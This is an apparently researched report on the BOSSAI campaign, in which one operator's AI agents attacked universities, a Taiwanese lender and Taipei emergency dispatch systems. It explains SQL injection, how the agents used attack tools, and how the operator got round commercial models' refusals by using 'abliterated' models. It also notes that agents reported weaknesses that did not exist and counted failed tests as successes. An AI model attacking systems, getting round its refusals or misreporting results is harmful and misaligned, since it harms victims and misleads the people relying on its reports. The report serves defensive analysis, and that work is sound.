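# Universities, Financial Firms and Government Systems Targeted in the BOSSAI Hacking Campaign

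## The BOSSAI campaign and how it became known

BOSSAI is a system of AI agents that a hacker in Taiwan used in 2026 to attack organisations at home and abroad. The name also refers to the hacking campaign. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks by itself. According to Acronis, the security company that uncovered the campaign, the person running the system (the "operator") aimed the agents at hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The targets included banks and lenders, universities, emergency services, military systems, online shops, gambling sites and telephone directories. At about ten of them, in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico, the agents collected data or got into systems. The best-known result is the theft of emergency dispatch records from Taipei, Taiwan's capital.

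Acronis published the first public account, *BOSSAI*, on 4 November 2026, crediting its Threat Research Unit and three of its researchers, Eliad Kimhy, Santiago Pontiroli and Subhajeet Singha. Cerrudo (2026) covered it the same day for the trade site eSecurity Planet in *One Hacker Used 12 AI Agents to Target Taiwan's Emergency Services*. On 9 November, The Hacker News published *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), in which the reporter Swati Khandelwal goes through the targets and compares Acronis' summary with its detailed findings. Reyes (2026) condensed that article within hours for the site 0dayNews in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*. On 18 November, the trade site IT Brief published a longer account by Lagonsin (2026), *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, with more on the software and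 on the victims outside Taipei.

All of these articles draw on the Acronis report, directly or at second hand. Where they agree, this shows only that the journalists read the report the same way.

### The operator's server

Acronis' evidence comes from the operator's own server, the platform from which the operator ran the attacks. The researchers first took it for a misconfigured development system. The Hacker News reports that it held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials and data from victims. Reyes and Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) both give the period of observation as 12 days.

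Investigators of a break-in usually start with traces on the victim's machines and try to work back to the attacker, often without success. Here the researchers could read the attacker's agent conversations directly. Such a conversation normally contains the instruction the agent received, each command it issued and the output, so the files also cover failed attempts and plans that came to nothing, which leave little or no trace on the victim's systems.

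A copy of a university's student records on the operator's server nearly proves that someone collected the data, but an agent's statement that it broke into a site is weak evidence. According to Lagonsin, some of the agents reported weaknesses that did not exist and classed failed tests as successes. More than half of the findings that one of the operator's testing tools rated high or critical were false. Each success an agent reported therefore needs to be checked against what the attacked site sent back. The files on the server also cannot show whether a victim's staff noticed the intrusion or have since fixed the weakness.

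Acronis watched the campaign for only twelve days. Taiwanese investigators say the attacks on fire-service systems began in April 2026. The stored conversations and command history presumably go back further than Acronis' observation, but its totals don't include anything that happened afterwards. The campaign was still under way, and in several countries the agents had scanned or queued targets but not yet attacked them.

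The researchers concluded from this material, with high confidence, that the operator is one person in Hualien City, on Taiwan's east coast. Taiwanese investigators have since named three suspects.

### How the system worked

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives a task in ordinary words and writes a command for a tool, such as a program that checks which services a server offers to the internet. Software around the model runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next command. The loop continues until the model produces a final report or a person stops it.

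BOSSAI's agents had many tools. Lagonsin lists Nmap, which maps the machines and services on a network; sqlmap, which looks for weaknesses in the databases behind websites; Hydra, which guesses passwords; Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks; and Ghidra, which takes programs apart for study. The agents accessed these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Security professionals use the same tools every day in penetration testing, where an organisation hires people to attack its own systems and report the weak points. The operator also used open-source platforms that automate such tests with AI agents.

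The campaign used 12 agents, nine of which were active in the period Acronis examined. Acronis describes their roles as separate but at times overlapping. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others scanned for weaknesses and attacked. The agents also wrote tools and drafted reports. The operation ran on a fleet of virtual private servers (rented shares of machines in data centres), local graphics processors and other rented computing power.

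The operator carried output from one agent to the next by hand, often by pasting one agent's report into another's conversation. The agents had no direct contact with one another, although Acronis's term for the arrangement, a "mesh", suggests otherwise. If a scanning agent listed ten promising websites, an attacking agent could start on them only after the operator had copied the list across.

Acronis criticises the operator for giving the models "excessive autonomy", which seems odd because a person moved every result by hand. Both can be true, because an agent worked alone within a task, under instructions not to bother the operator, and only the operator moved results between tasks. The campaign was therefore limited by how much one person had time to read, and the agents produced more material than one person could handle. Lagonsin quotes the researchers' conclusion that AI gave the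 attacker greater reach and capacity, but not necessarily greater sophistication.

### Refusals and altered models

Commercial AI models mostly refused to carry out attacks, so the operator fell back on weaker, altered models that ran on local machines. Acronis found that the commercial models did help build the infrastructure, but began to resist when a prompt asked for a weakness to find or exploit. Several repeatedly asked for proof that the work was legal and stopped when none came. A genuine penetration tester can provide an engagement letter, in which the client authorises the test. The researchers do not know how the models would have responded to a forged letter, so the case is poor evidence of how well such refusals hold up against more careful deception.

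Downloadable Chinese models also refused, so the operator turned to "abliterated" models, which are downloadable models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. The usual method is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and remove it from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model keeps most of its other abilities. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor can then run it privately, so no company sees the requests or can close the account.

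Running a model on a private machine limits its size, and smaller models are generally less capable. According to Acronis, the abliterated models were less effective, lacked computing resources, and made mistakes that created extra work for the operator. The Hacker News reports that almost all of the attacking agents' work still ran on these models.

### SQL injection

The technique used to obtain data from a Taiwanese lending firm and three Thai universities is decades old and does not require AI. Reyes likewise attributes the campaign's successes overall to default passwords, unprotected access points and SQL injection rather than new techniques.

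Most websites that hold records keep them in a database, which the website's program queries in a language such as SQL. For example, when a reader types "gardening" into a public library's catalogue search box, the program inserts the word into a prewritten request, in effect "list the books whose title contains gardening", and sends it to the database. A carelessly written program joins the reader's text directly to its own, so the database receives a single string with nothing to mark which words came from the reader.

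If a visitor types the equivalent of "gardening, and then list the names of all borrowers" in the database's own language, and the wording fits the grammar of the request, the database carries out both parts. The visitor has injected an instruction where the programmer expected a book title.

Specialists call a place where this works an injection point. It may be a search box, a login form or a number in a page's address. How much an attacker can get through it depends on what the database lets the website's program read, which is often every table the site uses. A confirmed injection point proves that the site has a serious weakness, but not that anyone copied records through it.

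The standard fix is the parameterised query. The programmer gives the database a request with a gap in it, and the database sets the structure of the request before it handles the visitor's text. That text arrives separately and, whatever it contains, can only fill the gap as a value to search for. In the library example, the visitor's odd request would lead to a search for a book called "gardening, and then list the names of all borrowers", which would find nothing. All the major database systems support parameterised queries. The flaw persists because one neglected form is enough to expose a site, and few organisations review old code that still works.

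### Acronis as the source

Acronis, which sells security products, is the only party known to have examined the server. Five weeks before the BOSSAI report, Taiwan's Central News Agency carried a company announcement, *Acronis推動AI原生策略 邁向MSP自主IT新時代* (中央社, 2026), in which Acronis promotes its protection software and describes itself as trusted by financial firms and government bodies in Taiwan. BOSSAI's targets include both kinds of organisation. *Acronis says AI is speeding up cyberattacks across cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Acronis has since cited the BOSSAI investigation in *TRU Cyber Pulse 2026*, its first threat report under that title, released in late November. In the same article, Gerald Caron, the company's chief information security officer, recommends "an AI-native platform that unifies protection, management, and automation", which is much the same wording Acronis uses to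 market its own platform.

An interest of this kind gives Acronis more reason to emphasise the hundreds of organisations and the eleven countries than the much smaller number of places where the agents got anything, and less reason to discuss failures. Yet its report gives many examples of agents that refused, invented findings or overwhelmed the operator with output, and its researchers call the failure rate of AI agents "severely underreported". This counts in the report's favour, but it does not replace a second examination of the files.

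The criminal case in Taiwan offers a partial check on Acronis' account. 張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*, reports for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that the Investigation Bureau has seized computers and phones from the suspects and others. The Bureau describes an automated attack system called BOSSAI, with several AI agents and virtual servers abroad, which broadly matches Acronis' description. But the article appeared on 16 November, twelve days after Acronis published the name, so Acronis' report may partly explain the match. The article also concerns Taiwan's emergency dispatch systems and has no new information about the universities, the lender or the telephone records that the operator gathered in Mexico.

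## What counts as a target, an attack and a breach

Acronis writes that the operator "targeted" hundreds of organisations. Lagonsin's article describes this as "cyber attacks against hundreds of organisations". According to the headline of springnews' *BOSSAI แฮกเกอร์คุม AI 12 ตัวโจมตีทั่วโลก...* (2026), a Thai article that credits Thailand's National Cyber Security Agency, the 12 agents attacked all over the world. The more detailed counts indicate a smaller campaign, in which the agents attacked or drew data from about 25 organisations, probably all in three countries, and obtained something from about ten.

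### From a list to a copied file

An organisation can figure in the campaign in five ways, which run from the least serious to the most serious:

- Listed: the operator or an agent put its name or internet address on a list of candidates. Nothing has touched its systems yet.
- Scanned: an agent sent requests to its systems to learn which services they offer and which software they run. Servers on the open internet receive such requests every day.
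- Attacked: an agent tried to get in, for example by guessing passwords or typing database commands into a form.
- Accessed: an agent got into a system, or read data that should have been closed to it.
- Data collected: the operator or an agent copied data from the system to the operator's server.

In an invented example, the operator asks an agent for colleges in a certain country, and one college's web address ends up in a text file, so the college is now listed. Another agent runs Nmap against the address and finds a web server and a mail server, which makes the college a scanned target. The operator pastes this result into the conversation of an attacking agent. It becomes an attack when that agent runs sqlmap against the college's online application form. One of sqlmap's tests tells the database to wait five seconds before answering. The answer comes five seconds late, so the database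 has probably carried out the instruction, and the agent notes an injection point, though it has not yet seen any records. It then requests the table names and gets a list that includes "applicants", which is access. When it requests that table row by row and saves the rows in a file, it has collected data.

The five-second delay is the hardest stage in this sequence to classify, and the public evidence on two Thai universities seems to stop at about that stage. Lagonsin reports confirmed injection points at both but no confirmed theft, while springnews says that checks on whether any data left are still under way. Nobody has shown that an agent read anything at either university, so on the public evidence both count as attacked rather than breached. Their administrators would be wise to assume a breach until they have gone through their logs.

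"Exposed" is not a stage in the sequence because it describes the state of a system, regardless of what an attacker has done. Data is exposed if anyone can reach it without logging in. An exposed system may be on no attacker's list and go unvisited for years, or several people may copy all its data in the same week. It stays exposed after the operator is arrested until someone secures it, and even then the data may already have been taken.

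### The campaign-wide counts

Acronis counts hundreds of organisations and eleven countries in the campaign as a whole. The Hacker News reports that the agents collected data or accessed systems at about ten organisations. According to Reyes, the agents attacked about 15 more organisations without a confirmed break-in, and had only scanned or queued targets in at least eight other countries.

| Furthest step | Organisations | Countries |
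|---|---|---|
| Listed or scanned | The rest of the "hundreds" | Eleven, at least eight of them with nothing further |
| Attacked, no confirmed break-in | About 15 | By elimination, Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico |
| Accessed, or data collected | About 10 | Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico |

The middle row relies on an inference by elimination. If there were eleven countries, and the agents had not yet attacked anyone in eight of them, then every attack was in the other three. The Hacker News and springnews both write "at least" eleven, so there may have been a failed attack in a twelfth country. Even so, the figure of eleven mostly reflects where the operator was looking for targets.

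"Hundreds" is vague too. If it means at least 200 organisations, the 25 or so that the agents attacked or took data from make up at most an eighth. Targets also aren't the same as organisations, because one organisation can run many systems. In Thailand the operator selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions, so counting each target as an organisation would overstate the number of organisations there roughly elevenfold. Accounts also differ on what was done at this stage. The Hacker News reports that the operator selected the 45 institutions, while springnews reports that the agents scanned all of them.

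Ten successes against 15 failures is a poor measure of the agents' skill because, in Thailand at least, the operator prioritized the sites that looked weakest, and some of the ten successes required no break-in. Without those advantages, the success rate would be remarkable for agents that Acronis describes as error-prone.

The Hacker News writes that the agents collected data *or* accessed systems at about ten organisations. According to springnews, they accessed systems *and* extracted data at about ten, which would put every one of them at the most serious step. At least one victim in The Hacker News' account doesn't fit that. The agents reached 18 or more database tables at a company that supplies fire-dispatch technology, but The Hacker News doesn't report that anyone copied them.

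### Which organisations make up the ten

Neither Reyes nor springnews breaks the figure down. It can be partly reconstructed from the publicly described victims, but the result is an inference and may not match how Acronis counted. The main uncertainty is whether to count systems or organisations. Taipei's dispatch system and its patient-record platform are separate systems, but the city's fire department probably runs both. In Mexico there were two collections of telephone records, one compiled by the operator from several sources and the other from a single directory site.

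| Victim | Furthest step on the public evidence | Counting systems | Counting organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Thai universities | Data collected | 3 | 3 |
| Taiwanese lending firm | Data collected | 1 | 1 |
| Taipei dispatch system | Data collected | 1 | 1, together with the patient platform |
| Taipei patient-record platform | Exposed data found; copying disputed | 1 | (counted above) |
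| Dispatch-technology vendor | Accessed | 1 | 1 |
| Mexican telephone records | Data collected, with no break-in described | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 9 | 7 |

If "about ten" means exactly ten, one to three victims remain unidentified. If it means nine to eleven, the number could be zero to four.

One candidate for the missing places is a mobile payment service that Lagonsin mentions, which let users link a bank card even when they entered the wrong security code. The agents or the operator must have tested the service to find this out, but it is unclear whether it belongs to the lending firm or to another company. The two Thai universities with confirmed injection points are also candidates. Adding them brings the count to nine organisations and eleven systems, and a writer might round either number to "about ten".

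The figure of "about ten" can't be read as ten hacked organisations. Mexico is one of the three countries, so Acronis must have counted at least one organisation there. Yet Reyes describes the larger Mexican file as a compilation from government statistics, postal code lists and data from the telecoms authority, and Lagonsin describes the smaller one as scraping, in which a program copies a website's pages one after another. Neither describes a break-in. Without Mexico and the patient platform, which required no login, six victims remain: the three universities, the lender, the vendor and the dispatch system. The dispatch system is uncertain, because The Hacker News reports that the agents pulled its records through its API, the interface through which other programs request data, and an API can also be open to anyone.

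The 15 failures are harder to trace. The Hacker News reports that the agents got no confirmed result from three central systems in Taiwan's emergency services or from the fire departments of five cities. The two Thai universities bring the total to ten. But the agents only scanned the fire departments to identify their software. By a strict definition that isn't an attack, so at least ten of the 15 failures remain unidentified.

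### Whether the medical data was stolen

According to the summary of Acronis' report, the breaches at universities and emergency services led to "confirmed data exfiltration of medical data and PII" (personally identifiable information), meaning the data was copied out of the victims' systems. The Hacker News noted that the report's detailed account of the Taipei patient platform describes the records only as exposed, open to anyone without a login. The records date from 2018 and include heart readings and ambulance video. Lagonsin's article lists emergency patient care records among the stolen data in its opening, but later describes the platform only as exposing them.

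The two statements are consistent if the summary uses "medical data" loosely, to mean the dispatch records rather than data from the patient platform. The agents did extract the dispatch records, which contain the type of response and a street-level location. A record of an ambulance going to a particular street for a particular kind of emergency is close to health information about someone who lives there.

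It is also possible that the agents copied a little from the platform without anyone intending to take the archive. To report that a site holds heart readings and video, an agent has to open some records, or at least read their labels. Whatever it reads stays as text in its stored conversation on the operator's server, so fragments of patients' records may well be there for this reason alone. This would technically count as data collection, but a handful of records in a log would expose patients far less than a complete copy of the archive.

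The public evidence supports the claim that the platform was open and that an agent found it, but not the stronger claim that the operator took the patient archive. The platform's traffic records could probably show whether the archive was copied, since video files are large and copying them in bulk would send an unusual amount of data to a few addresses.

### Successes that never happened

The agents' own reports are not enough to answer such questions. At Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw in Apache, a widely used web server program, that would have let an attacker run commands on the machine. According to The Hacker News, the flaw did not exist.

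Such errors are common in automated testing. A scanner often looks up the version number a server sends in a list of known flaws. But suppliers frequently fix a flaw without changing the version number, so a repaired server can look vulnerable. The five-second test has a similar weakness, because a server may respond five seconds late simply because it is busy. Careful testers repeat the test with different delays and check that the response times change to match.

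BOSSAI added two more sources of error. A language model had to interpret the tool's output and, as Radar Digital reports, sometimes mistook a failed attempt for a successful one. The operator then pasted these reports into other agents' conversations, where a false finding would look the same as a real one. More than half of one tool's serious findings were false, so a list of twenty would contain fewer than ten real weaknesses, and an attacker would still have to exploit one to gain access. Springnews is therefore right that AI made the search for flaws fast, but wrong that it made the search accurate.

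Lagonsin notes that the altered models sometimes missed targets, so an agent's report of failure doesn't prove that a site was safe.

### What would confirm a breach

A victim can check whether data found on the operator's server is real by comparing a sample of the rows with its own database. A model can make up a weakness and even plausible records, but it cannot guess thousands of real student numbers. Matching data could still come from an older leak, because hackers trade and download such data. The agent's stored conversation can rule this out if it contains the request that produced the file, with a matching time.

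The other good source is the victim's own records. A web server normally logs the time of each request, the address it came from, the page requested and how much data was sent back. If the attacker put an injected command in a page's address, the log shows it in full. If the attacker typed it into a form, the standard log usually omits the text, though a long run of requests to the same form still stands out. Springnews reports that ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response centre, has advised organisations to watch their logs for scanning and unusual extraction of data.

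In the criminal case in Taiwan, such records helped police reach a firmer conclusion than Acronis, which found no confirmed access to the National Fire Agency's login portal. According to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), a police task force compared records of abnormal connections with other digital evidence and concluded that the suspects had broken into systems of that agency and of the fire department in Taoyuan, a city west of Taipei. 詹 (2026), writing for Taiwan's public broadcaster in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, reports the same finding and dates the scheme to April.

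No court has yet tested these allegations. They do not necessarily contradict Acronis, whose researchers watched for 12 days and whose finding concerns one portal. The agency has other systems, and the police were looking at a period of months. "No confirmed access" means that the researchers found no proof of entry in the operator's files. The victim's logs may still contain proof, but someone has to check them. The Taoyuan fire department told 張 that it changed the security of its system connections after receiving intelligence, which suggests that the warning came from outside.

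## The Thai universities

In Thailand the agents targeted universities. They listed 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three of them by SQL injection, in which a website's database runs a visitor's text as a command. The Hacker News reported these figures on 9 November. Three days later springnews published a fuller Thai account, citing a Facebook post by Thailand's National Cyber Security Agency. It adds that the stolen data concerned administrators and students, and that two more universities had the same kind of flaw, though it was still unconfirmed whether they had lost any data.

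The agency's post gives the story official backing but probably no new evidence. Its totals match those from Acronis, and springnews attributes the findings on the three universities to the researchers' analysis and does not mention an inspection by the agency. The article credits only the agency but contains stray reference numbers, so it is hard to tell which sentences come from the post. The Thai wording suggests that someone was still checking the two other universities on 12 November. That could be the agency, the universities or Acronis, or the phrase may be a loose way of writing "unconfirmed".

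The medical data in Acronis' summary could have come from Thai universities, some of which run hospitals. But springnews mentions no medical data at the universities, and Taiwan's emergency services remain the more likely source.

### Selected or scanned

The Hacker News reports that the agents selected the 489 targets. Springnews reports that they scanned 45 universities, and that 489 connection points or subsystems within the survey might be open to attack. The difference matters most to the 40 institutions where nobody has reported a flaw, because a scan normally leaves entries in a university's logs, while a selection may leave no trace. For example, when a website gets a security certificate, the issuer normally enters its address in a public register. Anyone can search these registers for addresses that end in a university's name, so an agent could compile hundreds of them without contacting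 any university.

The two accounts may describe successive steps. The list has about eleven targets per institution, so the agents must have looked beyond each main website for other systems, such as admissions pages, library catalogues and faculty sites. The operator also gave priority to sites that looked weak, and an agent usually has to load at least a page or two to judge that. Some scanning is therefore likely, but only springnews reports that it reached all 45 universities.

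Neither account supports a claim that the agents attacked all 45, and 489 points that *might* be open to attack are not 489 flaws.

### The yield

The agents are known to have taken data from three of the 45 listed institutions (6.7%). Including the two universities where they found a flaw but there was no confirmed theft, the total is five (11.1%).

The success rate per system is unknown because nobody has published how many systems the agents took data from. It could be three, or more if they found several weak sites at one university. Dividing three by 489 gives 0.6%, but this divides a number of universities by a number of systems.

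Even if the 0.6% figure were right, it would offer little reassurance, because an attacker needs only one weak system per university. If each system independently had a 0.6% chance of leaking data, a university with eleven systems would have about a 6.5% chance of losing data through at least one of them, close to the actual 6.7%. Real systems are not independent, since one programmer may have made the same mistake on six faculty sites, but the calculation shows why a university with many small websites is hard to defend.

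The agents' success rate against the Thai universities they seriously attacked appears to have been much higher than 6.7%, because that figure counts all 45 universities on the list and the agents did not attack every one. They attacked at least five, counting the three they took data from and the two with the confirmed flaw. Reyes puts the number of organisations attacked without a confirmed break-in at about 15 for the whole campaign. Three of those were central systems in Taiwan's emergency services, so at most 12 were Thai universities. Including the three successes, the agents therefore attacked between five and 15 universities and took data from 20% to 60% of them. At least 30 of the 45 were only listed or scanned. These estimates depend on Reyes' figure, which is rounded.

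Another AI-run campaign was far less successful. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, an article from RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, relays an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker's AI tried more than 460 targets and broke into none by itself. A person working by hand broke into all three confirmed victims through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which manages remote access to company networks. The AI's two autonomous attempts failed because the targets required a login or had left a risky automatic login switched off. An injectable search box on a public university page has no such barrier, which may explain BOSSAI's greater success better than the quality of its agents, since they ran on weak models.

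### What the records make possible

Springnews warns of impersonation, fraudulent calls and break-ins at other systems. These are general risks of leaked data, and nobody has reported anyone using the Thai records in these ways.

Administrator records are dangerous to lose because an attacker may be able to log in with them. A website's table of administrators typically holds user names, email addresses and stored passwords. Springnews mentions administrators' passwords when it discusses the risks, but does not list them among the data taken. If the agents did copy them, how useful they are depends on how the sites stored them. A well-built site keeps only a hash, a scrambled version that cannot be turned back into the password. An attacker can still scramble millions of guesses and look for a match, which quickly finds a password like "admin1234" but almost never a long random one. With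 a working password, the attacker can log in as the administrator and perhaps change pages, create accounts or read data that the injection did not reach. If the administrator uses the same password for email, the attacker can get into that account too.

Student records are mainly useful for deception. A caller who knows a student's name, number and faculty can plausibly pose as the registry and demand an overdue fee. The records stay useful for years because a student's name and date of birth, unlike a password, stay the same after a breach.

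They can also be combined with other leaks. Post Today's review of the year's attacks, *ย้อนมองไทยท่ามกลางวิกฤติโลก เมื่อภัยไซเบอร์ใกล้ตัวกว่าที่คิด* (2026), describes criminals selling Thai population records with names, addresses, identity numbers, parents' details and entitlements to medical treatment. A fraudster who bought these records could match them by name to a list of students. The attackers in that case did not need advanced techniques, because an official had downloaded a file containing malicious software on a system that lacked security updates.

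### ThaiCERT's advice

Springnews lists six recommendations from ThaiCERT. Only the first two deal with the flaw itself.

| Recommendation | Effect on an attack by SQL injection |
|---|---|
| Check websites and APIs regularly for flaws | Can find the injection point before an attacker does |
| Update systems and close flaws as soon as they come to light | Removes the injection point, provided someone repairs the faulty code |
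| Use multi-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone | Doesn't stop the injection, but makes stolen passwords less useful |
| Limit access to data by role | Doesn't stop the injection, but can reduce what it reaches |
| Watch logs for scanning and unusual extraction | May reveal the attack in time to interrupt the copying |
| Rehearse the response to an incident | Shortens the time between discovery and repair |

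Multi-factor authentication protects well against guessed or stolen passwords, but an injection through a public form bypasses the login page. For role-based access, the account that matters here is the one the website uses to log in to the database, rather than staff accounts. If that account can read only the book table, an injection through the library's search page exposes a list of books, but if it can read everything, the same flaw exposes student records.

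The advice to "update systems" also has limited use for software that a university wrote itself, such as a ten-year-old application form, because no supplier issues updates for it. Someone has to find the faulty query and rewrite it as a parameterised one. The six points don't include that advice, perhaps because ThaiCERT addressed them to all organisations rather than to programmers.

The same limit applies to an order that came two weeks before Acronis published its report. On 22 October, รัตนภักดี (2026), writing for the Thai newspaper Daily News, reported that the higher-education ministry was to check and upgrade systems running on PHP, with particular attention to universities and teaching hospitals. PHP is a programming language used to build many websites. Upgrading it fixes flaws in PHP itself, but not most mistakes in the programs universities have written in it. The order shows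 that the government already considered university websites vulnerable, but not that it knew of BOSSAI.

Other official steps that autumn were not necessarily responses to the BOSSAI campaign. Bangkokbiznews' *สแกน'แฮกเกอร์'เขย่าชาติ สมช.ยกระดับภัยไซเบอร์* (2026) reported on 10 November that the National Security Council was giving cyber threats a higher priority. The council had many other reasons to do so, as ThaiCERT counted 3,502 attacks on Thailand in ten months of 2026, according to Post Today. At the end of the month ThaiCERT issued a warning about hackers with AI agents, but Post Today's *ThaiCERT เตือนแฮกเกอร์ระดมใช้ AI เจาะระบบ ไทยเสี่ยงตกเป็นเป้า* (2026) shows that it concerned a different group, GT13. The warning's advice to install security updates urgently suits the GT13 case better, because the organisations at risk used widely shared software.

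### The duty to notify

Thailand's *Personal Data Protection Act* (2019) requires an organisation that controls personal data to report a breach. According to the English text in PDPA Thailand's *Section 37*, it must notify the data protection regulator promptly, if possible no more than 72 hours after learning of the breach. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned without delay and explain what it is doing to remedy the harm. The Thai wording in SEC Thailand's *การแจ้งเหตุละเมิดข้อมูลส่วนบุคคล*, a presentation from the securities regulator, matches this.

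Under the regulator's 2022 rules, as the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins summarises them in *Thailand PDPC Notification on Data Breaches* (2022), unauthorised access to personal data is a breach if it results from a failure of security measures. The data need not be copied. By this definition, the three universities clearly suffered breaches. The two others did only if someone read personal data through the flaw.

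It is less certain whether the three universities had to tell their students. The regulator's guide, the Office of the Personal Data Protection Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines and report a personal data violation* (2022), bases the level of risk on the facts of each case. A list of names and faculties might not count as high risk, but identity numbers or reusable passwords probably would. The duty to inform the regulator almost certainly applied, because a hacker had deliberately copied the records and it would be hard to argue that this posed no risk.

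The 72 hours start when the university knows of the breach. The press coverage names no university, so a victim could have learned of it only through a warning from Acronis or the authorities, or by discovering it itself. If the agency had told a university on 12 November, the deadline would have been 15 November. But a warning may not count as knowledge. At NIDA, a graduate institute in Bangkok, staff must report the details internally within 24 hours, and NIDA's *แบบแจ้งเหตุการละเมิดข้อมูลส่วนบุคคล* (2024) counts these from the day the institute's technology office delivers its findings in writing. If the regulator accepted the same starting point for the 72 hours, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline.

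Public universities treat the duty to report breaches as applying to them. Khon Kaen University's *คู่มือแนวทางการประเมินความเสี่ยงและแจ้งเหตุละเมิดข้อมูลส่วนบุคคล* (2025), a manual for assessing and reporting personal data breaches, includes worked examples, a flow chart and the text of the rules. Both documents are older than the BOSSAI report, and no published account connects either institution with the campaign.

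### What is undisclosed

Neither The Hacker News nor springnews names the universities, quotes a statement from one, or gives the number of records, the dates of the attacks or the exact fields copied. It is also unclear whether the universities have repaired the flaws and told their students. A report to the regulator doesn't have to be public, so the lack of public information doesn't show that anyone broke the law.

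There is a good reason to withhold the names until the repairs are done, because naming a university with an open flaw would attract other attackers. But this leaves students at all 45 institutions with no way to find out whether theirs is one of the three.

The number of records could range from a handful to a whole student register, depending partly on the type of flaw. Some injection points return whole rows of a table at once. Others reveal information only through delays, so the attacker has to ask the database yes-or-no questions and time the answers. Each character takes about seven questions. A record of 100 characters needs about 700, which take roughly half an hour if half of them trigger a five-second delay. At that rate, an agent that asked one question at a time for twelve days, the length of Acronis' observation, would get fewer than 600 records. Shorter delays or parallel requests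 would speed this up. Acronis could determine the number by counting the rows on the operator's server.

The dates matter because organisations don't keep their logs indefinitely. If the agents attacked a university in the spring, it may have deleted its record of the requests before anyone checked.

According to The Hacker News, Acronis' report does not make clear whether anyone informed the affected organisations. The Thai agency knew of the case by 12 November, but may have learned of it from the published report. Notification is better documented for an earlier attack on Thailand's Finance Ministry that used AI agents. The security firm Hunt.io notified ThaiCERT and the agency on 15 July, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The ministry did not publicly acknowledge the incident.

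Other Thai institutions have disclosed much more. According to Post Today's review of the year, the country's securities depository detected an attack on 25 July, and its announcement listed the kinds of data leaked, including identity and bank account numbers. About 200,000 accounts were affected. In November the securities regulator disclosed a leak that included passwords and involved only 155 people at ten companies.

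길 (2026), in *부산대 1만 2천여 계정 유출..대학가 해킹 비상*, reports that a member of South Korea's National Assembly obtained education ministry figures on a series of university hacks unrelated to BOSSAI. The figures show more than 68,600 leaked records at 18 universities, with about 12,000 accounts at Pusan National University alone. Some of the universities began to respond only after the ministry contacted them.

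## The Taiwanese lender and the Mexican telephone records

The operator obtained personal data from a lending firm in Taiwan and telephone listings in Mexico, as well as from the universities and Taiwan's emergency services. At the lending firm, the agents read a database they should not have been able to access. In Mexico, the operator compiled a list of households, though nobody has described a break-in there.

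### The lending firm

The agents used SQL injection to take data from an account table at the firm, according to The Hacker News. Lagonsin adds that the firm's website used Microsoft SQL Server, a common commercial database, and had 16 confirmed injection points.

An injection point is a vulnerable input, not a break-in. Tools such as sqlmap check each input on a site separately, so if a programmer copied the same careless code into 16 forms, one mistake would be counted 16 times. The firm has to repair all of them, because an attacker needs only one. The true number could be lower, since BOSSAI's agents often reported flaws that did not exist, but the extracted data shows that at least one was real.

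An attacker who uses an injection to read tables in SQL Server may also be able to take over the server. The database has a built-in command that runs programs on the machine. Microsoft ships it switched off, but an attacker can switch it on if the website logs in to the database with administrator rights. No published account reports that this happened at the lender.

The contents of the account table are unclear. On most websites, such a table holds login details like user names, email addresses, phone numbers and hashed passwords. At a lender, it could instead hold loan accounts, with each borrower's name, identity number, debt and repayments. A fraudster could learn from loan records who owes money and how much. Lagonsin calls the victim a "lending services firm", which could also mean a broker that passes applications on to banks. A broker's table might include people who never received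 a loan.

Lagonsin reports that the agents extracted an administrator table with 2,563 rows from one of the Thai universities. Few universities have that many people running a website, so despite its name the table probably also included ordinary staff or old accounts. The lender's name is not public, nor are the number of rows extracted, the number of customers affected or the fields copied.

Acronis's summary places the confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers and does not mention the lender. The researchers more likely named only the most serious cases than left the lender out because they were less sure about it. The Hacker News and Lagonsin both describe extracted data, and the summary does not claim to be complete.

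If the table held contact details, a fraudster could reach the firm's customers before the firm warns them. *Security incidents at Taiwanese e-commerce and e-invoicing providers* (anoni.net, 2026) describes an unrelated Taiwanese case in which this happened. Merchants on the shop platform BVShop said their customers received scam emails containing real order data one day after BVShop detected abnormal access and one day before it began notifying merchants. A caller who knew the details of someone's loan could be just as convincing, for example by offering to refinance it for a fee.

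### Other banks and lenders

Acronis lists "banks and lenders" among the targets, but the lending firm is the only one with a reported data theft. The others may be among the 15 or so organisations that the agents attacked without a confirmed break-in, or the operator may only have listed or scanned them.

The only other financial finding is that a mobile payment service accepted a bank card with the wrong security code. The code, usually three digits printed on the card, is meant to show that the user has the card. Payment-industry rules forbid shops from storing it after a purchase, so stolen lists of card numbers often lack it. A service that accepts any code makes those lists more useful, although the bank may still ask the cardholder to confirm by phone. Nobody has reported that the operator linked another person's card.

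The Brazilian newspaper Estadão later described the campaign's Mexican targets as financial organisations in *IAs permitem que cibercriminosos ataquem vários países ao mesmo tempo*, its 26 November article on Acronis' annual threat report. Lagonsin and Reyes describe only telephone records in Mexico. The agents may also have scanned Mexican banks, or someone may have named the wrong sector when summarising the campaign in one sentence. The article does not name a Mexican bank or report any data taken from one.

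Two other Taiwanese incidents from the same month are easy to confuse with the theft from the lender:

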